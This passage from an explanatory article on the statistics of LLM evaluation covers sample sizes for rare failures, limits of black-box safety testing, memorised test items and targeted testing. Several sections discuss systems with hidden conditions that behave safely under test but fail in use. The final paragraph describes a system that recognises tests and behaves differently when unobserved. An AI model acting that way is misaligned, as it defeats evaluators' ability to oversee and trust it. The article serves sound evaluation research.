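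A diagram can show such details more clearly. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws a line from a better system down to a worse one only where the data support that order. In the example, lines would run from A to C and D and from B to D, but not from B to C. Apart from ties, the data leave five possible orders of the eight systems, and one diagram represents them all. But the method assumes that the sample size is fixed in advance.

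The systems in an unresolved pair may still differ. In the running example, A and B differ by two percentage points, and more questions would eventually show it. To report them as practically equal, the evaluator has to choose a margin before testing and then show that they differ by no more than that margin.

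## Differences that behavioural tests cannot reveal

Some differences, unlike the one between A and B, appear only in situations that the test rarely or never includes. Suppose D always abandons a correct answer if the user has mentioned being a doctor, while E treats doctors like anyone else. With other users, D's abandonment rate is still 13.0% and E's is 18.4%. Each test counted below is one conversation with one system, or one prompt and its reply.

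### Rare situations

If a situation makes up a share ε of the test conversations, m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m.

| Frequency of the situation | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 300,000 |

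If one test conversation in 10,000 includes a doctor, 1,000 tests will probably include none. Even if D gave in to a doctor in one test, that wouldn't show that the user's job was the cause, because D also gives in to 13% of other users.

Many published safety tests are too short to find rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time. It would pass even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time. If the model failed on one prompt in 100, seven of the eight sets would be long enough to give a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

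If a system passes all n tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. If systems D and E both pass all 2,100, either could have a failure rate of 0.14% and the other a rate of zero, so the evaluator has no basis for ranking them.

Ranking two systems by a rare failure takes far more tests than finding one failure. By the formula for separate scores, telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes

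7.85 × (0.001 + 0.002)/0.001² ≈ 23,500

tests with each system, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If one rate is r and the other is twice as high, the number is about 23.5/r, so failures that are ten times rarer take ten times as many tests.

Failures can also be rare among the replies to a single prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly through a small Gemma model. The estimated failure rate was near zero with few replies per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time, a sample of 20 replies will contain no harmful ones about two times in three.

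### Forecasting from a small test

An evaluator may be able to estimate the risk from rare failures without observing any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour in one reply. It takes the ten highest probabilities in a small test and converts each probability p to −log(−log p). On that scale, the highest values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set.

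Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This may be accurate enough to warn a developer, but it is too rough to rank similar systems. Tenfold errors in opposite directions could reverse the order of two systems whose risks differ almost a hundredfold.

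Most of the experiments also used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which requires grey-box access. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to estimate each probability from many replies. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in actual use.

### Situations that are rare in tests but common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a system whose behaviour changes under a hidden condition, which holds for at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share u of the inputs the system receives in use. When the condition doesn't hold, the system's outputs are indistinguishable from those of a safe system. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on little snow and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every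 trip. In the running example, suppose a hospital adopts D and 10% of the users there mention being doctors.

The first result concerns an evaluator who draws m tests at random from the test distribution. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the failure rate in use, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(uL/4)(1 − ε)^m

L is the difference in failure rate between inputs where the condition holds and inputs where it doesn't. For D, L is 0.87, because D gives in to 100% of doctors and 13% of other users. If ε is one in 10,000, u is 10% and there are 1,000 tests, the bound is 2.0 percentage points.

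The proof compares D with an imaginary version of D that treats doctors like anyone else. In the hospital, the two systems' abandonment rates would be 21.7% and 13.0%, but 1,000 random tests will probably show no difference between them. An evaluator who always guessed halfway between the two rates would be off by about 4.4 percentage points. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is therefore between 2.0 and 4.4 points.

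For adaptive testing, the bound is much weaker:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

In the same example, this is only 0.002 points. The proof uses a system whose hidden condition holds for a randomly chosen share ε of all possible inputs, so no question is more likely than another to find it. But the condition is then also rare in use, on average, which is why the bound contains ε instead of u. The theorem doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator would miss a common condition such as talking to doctors, because the evaluator could ask questions as a doctor. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a system can hide a condition that is common in use from any evaluator who sees only outputs and has realistic computing power.

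Srivastava then argues that access to the system's internals avoids these limits. The evaluator uses a probe, a classifier that reads the system's internal computations and flags inputs for which the condition holds. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, the theorem requires about 62,000 inputs from actual use, and as many from the test distribution, to estimate the failure rate within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

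This argument assumes that the evaluator has inputs from actual use and knows how accurate the probe is. An evaluator with such inputs could get the same guarantee without the probe, by running the system on about 740 of them and judging the outputs. The theorem's advantage therefore comes from the sample of real use rather than from internal access.

The paper's correction for probe errors is also mistaken, because with an imperfect probe it is exact only if the condition holds for half of the inputs. Suppose the condition holds for 10% of inputs and always causes failure, and the system never fails on other inputs. With a 90% accurate probe, the corrected estimate of the failure rate under the condition would be 56% instead of 100%. Internal access may still help in practice, for example by suggesting which conditions to test, but this theorem doesn't establish how much.

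All the bounds describe the worst case. Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions of this kind.

### Several known environments

Testing works much better if the evaluator knows where people will use the system. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) call each distribution of inputs an environment. They ask how many tests it takes to estimate a system's average score in K environments at once, each to within a tolerance t.

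If the environments have no inputs in common, results from one reveal nothing about the others, and the number of tests is at least of order K/t². If they overlap, one test result can count towards several. The evaluator draws inputs from a single mixture q and, for environment i, weights each result by p_i/q, which is how much more common that input is in environment i than in the mixture. With failure probability δ, the number of tests is then of order

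(1 + V) · log(K/δ)/t²

V measures how badly the best mixture fits the environment it fits worst:

V = min over q of max over i of ( Σ p_i(z)²/q(z) − 1 )

where the sum runs over all inputs z. Suppose 30 environments each contain a different half of one pool of questions. Drawing from the whole pool gives each result a weight of 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. Estimating all 30 averages within five points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 3,000 tests, compared with about 42,500 if the evaluator tests each environment separately.

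Wu and colleagues also prove that the logarithm of K is necessary, even for adaptive testing. They show that the dependence on V is necessary too, provided no environment concentrates on inputs that the evaluator almost never draws. Whether it is necessary without that condition is an open question.

For the hospital, the factor in the formula corresponding to 1 + V is about 101 if all tests come from the original mix, with one doctor in 10,000. Drawing half of the tests from the hospital's mix reduces it to at most 2, but the evaluator can do this only if they know that mix. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the environments, whereas Srivastava's evaluator knows nothing about the environment in use.

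### Rules without exceptions

An evaluator may want to certify that a system follows a rule on every input, for example that it always adds correctly. This is a claim about each possible input and not about an average. Wu and colleagues prove that for inputs of n binary digits, no method can estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, with a success probability of two-thirds for every system, unless it uses more than

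2^(n−2) / (2M + 1)

tests. The theorem covers all systems that a moderately sized logic circuit could reproduce. The proof compares a perfect system with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. With fewer tests than the formula requires, the evaluator misses the block at least three-quarters of the time. The results are then the same for both systems, and any estimate is wrong for at least one of them. A program can contain such an exception easily, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

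There are about 1.1 trillion ways to add two numbers below 2²⁰, or roughly a million. If the same count applies, 137 million tests are not enough to distinguish a system that gets every sum right from one that gets 2,001 wrong.

However, those 2,001 sums are only one in 550 million of the possible sums. An evaluator who draws 3,000 sums at random and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. Tests can show that failures are rare, but they generally can't show that failures never happen.

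Wu and colleagues mention an exception, a system known to compute a parity function, which reports whether the number of ones at certain positions in the input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose a wrong one with 99.9% probability. So few tests are enough because the evaluator already knows a great deal about how the system can fail. There is no comparable guarantee for a language model.

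### Test items seen in training

Even tests from the right distribution can mislead if the developer trained the system on them. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers an evaluator who sees a system's outputs only on test items that may have been in its training data. Two systems might both answer every test item correctly, while one gets everything else right and the other gets everything else wrong. The evaluator sees the same outputs from both, so the estimated accuracy of at least one must be off by at least half the total probability of the inputs outside the test.

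Evaluation is possible only if a fairly small number of inputs accounts for most of what users ask. Talwar gives the example of Reddit, where the 1,000 most common words make up nearly three-quarters of all word occurrences and the 10,000 most common make up nearly 93%. With 10,000 sampled words, no method can guarantee an average error below about 3.5 points.

Talwar's method gives a valid estimate when inputs are concentrated enough, but its guarantee requires many samples. Suppose 100 questions make up 95% of what people ask a transport company's chatbot. The theorem requires about 264,000 questions sampled from real use, each with its correct answer, to estimate the chatbot's accuracy within 20 percentage points with 95% confidence. Most would be repeats, so the chatbot would have to answer far fewer. About 50 fresh questions that could not have influenced training would give the same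 guarantee.

The number is so large because the developer's system may fail on questions that appear as often as others in the sample but are more common in use. Talwar proves that, for some scoring rules, no method can reduce this number by more than logarithmic factors.

Fresh questions with known answers solve the problem of memorised answers. If the evaluator doesn't know the answers to the fresh questions, further queries help only when the correct answers follow a rule of a known type. Parity functions are again the simplest case. The answer for an input x can be calculated from the answers for a random input r and for x with its digits flipped wherever r has a 1. The evaluator can therefore check a possibly memorised answer for x against the answers to two random inputs, and repeating this with other random inputs gives a corrected answer.

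Talwar's evaluator compares these corrected answers with the known answers on the old test items, and compares the system's direct answers with its corrected ones on fresh inputs. Together, the two comparisons give an upper bound on the system's error rate. The evaluator still needs enough known answers to determine the rule, and general questions and conversations usually have no such rule. In the running example, a script that writes new arithmetic problems and calculates their answers would be much simpler.

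### What a ranking still shows

These results limit what a ranking shows about untested situations, but they don't overturn a ranking of behaviour in the situations tested. With one doctor in 10,000 conversations, D's weakness raises its average abandonment rate by less than 0.01 points. D still ranks above E on that mix, and a test that happens to include no doctors would give practically the same result.

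In the hospital, D's rate is 21.7% and E's is 18.4%, so E ranks higher. The order changes once doctors make up more than about 6% of users. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of contexts, but using the first one to choose a system for the hospital would be a mistake.

The running example also leaves out some situations. Its user never expresses mild doubt, for example, so ε is zero for that kind of objection, and no number of these tests would show how the systems respond to it.

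Training on the test items is a more serious problem, because a system may then behave differently on new questions from the same distribution. The ranking still holds for the test items, but evaluators rarely care about those alone. Talwar notes that image models scored noticeably lower on new test images than on old benchmarks, though their order stayed largely the same. This is reassuring when all developers have had similar exposure to a test. If only D's developer had trained on the questions, D could move above A without doing any better on new ones.

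### Targeted tests

An evaluator can create a rare situation instead of waiting for it to come up by chance. If half of the conversations mention that the user is a doctor, ε rises from one in 10,000 to one half. Three conversations that mention this are enough with each system to rank D below E for doctors, because D gives in all three times and E would do so only 0.6% of the time. The evaluator can then calculate each system's average for any mix of doctors and other users by weighting the two groups' results by their shares.

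Structured tests can also find conditions that combine features in ways the evaluator hasn't thought of. Suppose the evaluator lists 20 yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether the user is a doctor and whether the question concerns medicine, and sets each one at random in every test. A condition that depends on two of these features then occurs in a quarter of the tests, however rare it is in ordinary use. The table shows how quickly this advantage shrinks as the condition depends on more features.

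| Features that must match | Share of tests | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

An evaluator can also apply importance sampling to a model's replies, by drawing them from a modified process that fails more often and then weighting them to correct for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples of this kind gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But the weights depend on how likely the original model was to produce each reply, which an evaluator can't tell from outputs alone. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the modified process by drawing more of its samples from continuations of partly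 written replies that seem likely to end in failure. The method identifies these from the model's internal representations, so a black-box evaluator can't use it either.

Targeting works only if it covers the situations that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that importance sampling can give very unreliable estimates when the modified process rarely produces some of the original model's failures, even if it produces many others. Likewise, a list of 20 features doesn't help if the condition depends on a twenty-first that never varies in the tests. To calculate an average over actual use, the evaluator also has to know how often each situation occurs.

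A system may even be able to recognise when it is being tested, a possibility Srivastava gives as one motivation for the bounds. If D behaves differently only when it detects no test, ε is zero in every test it recognises, and targeting other features won't change that.
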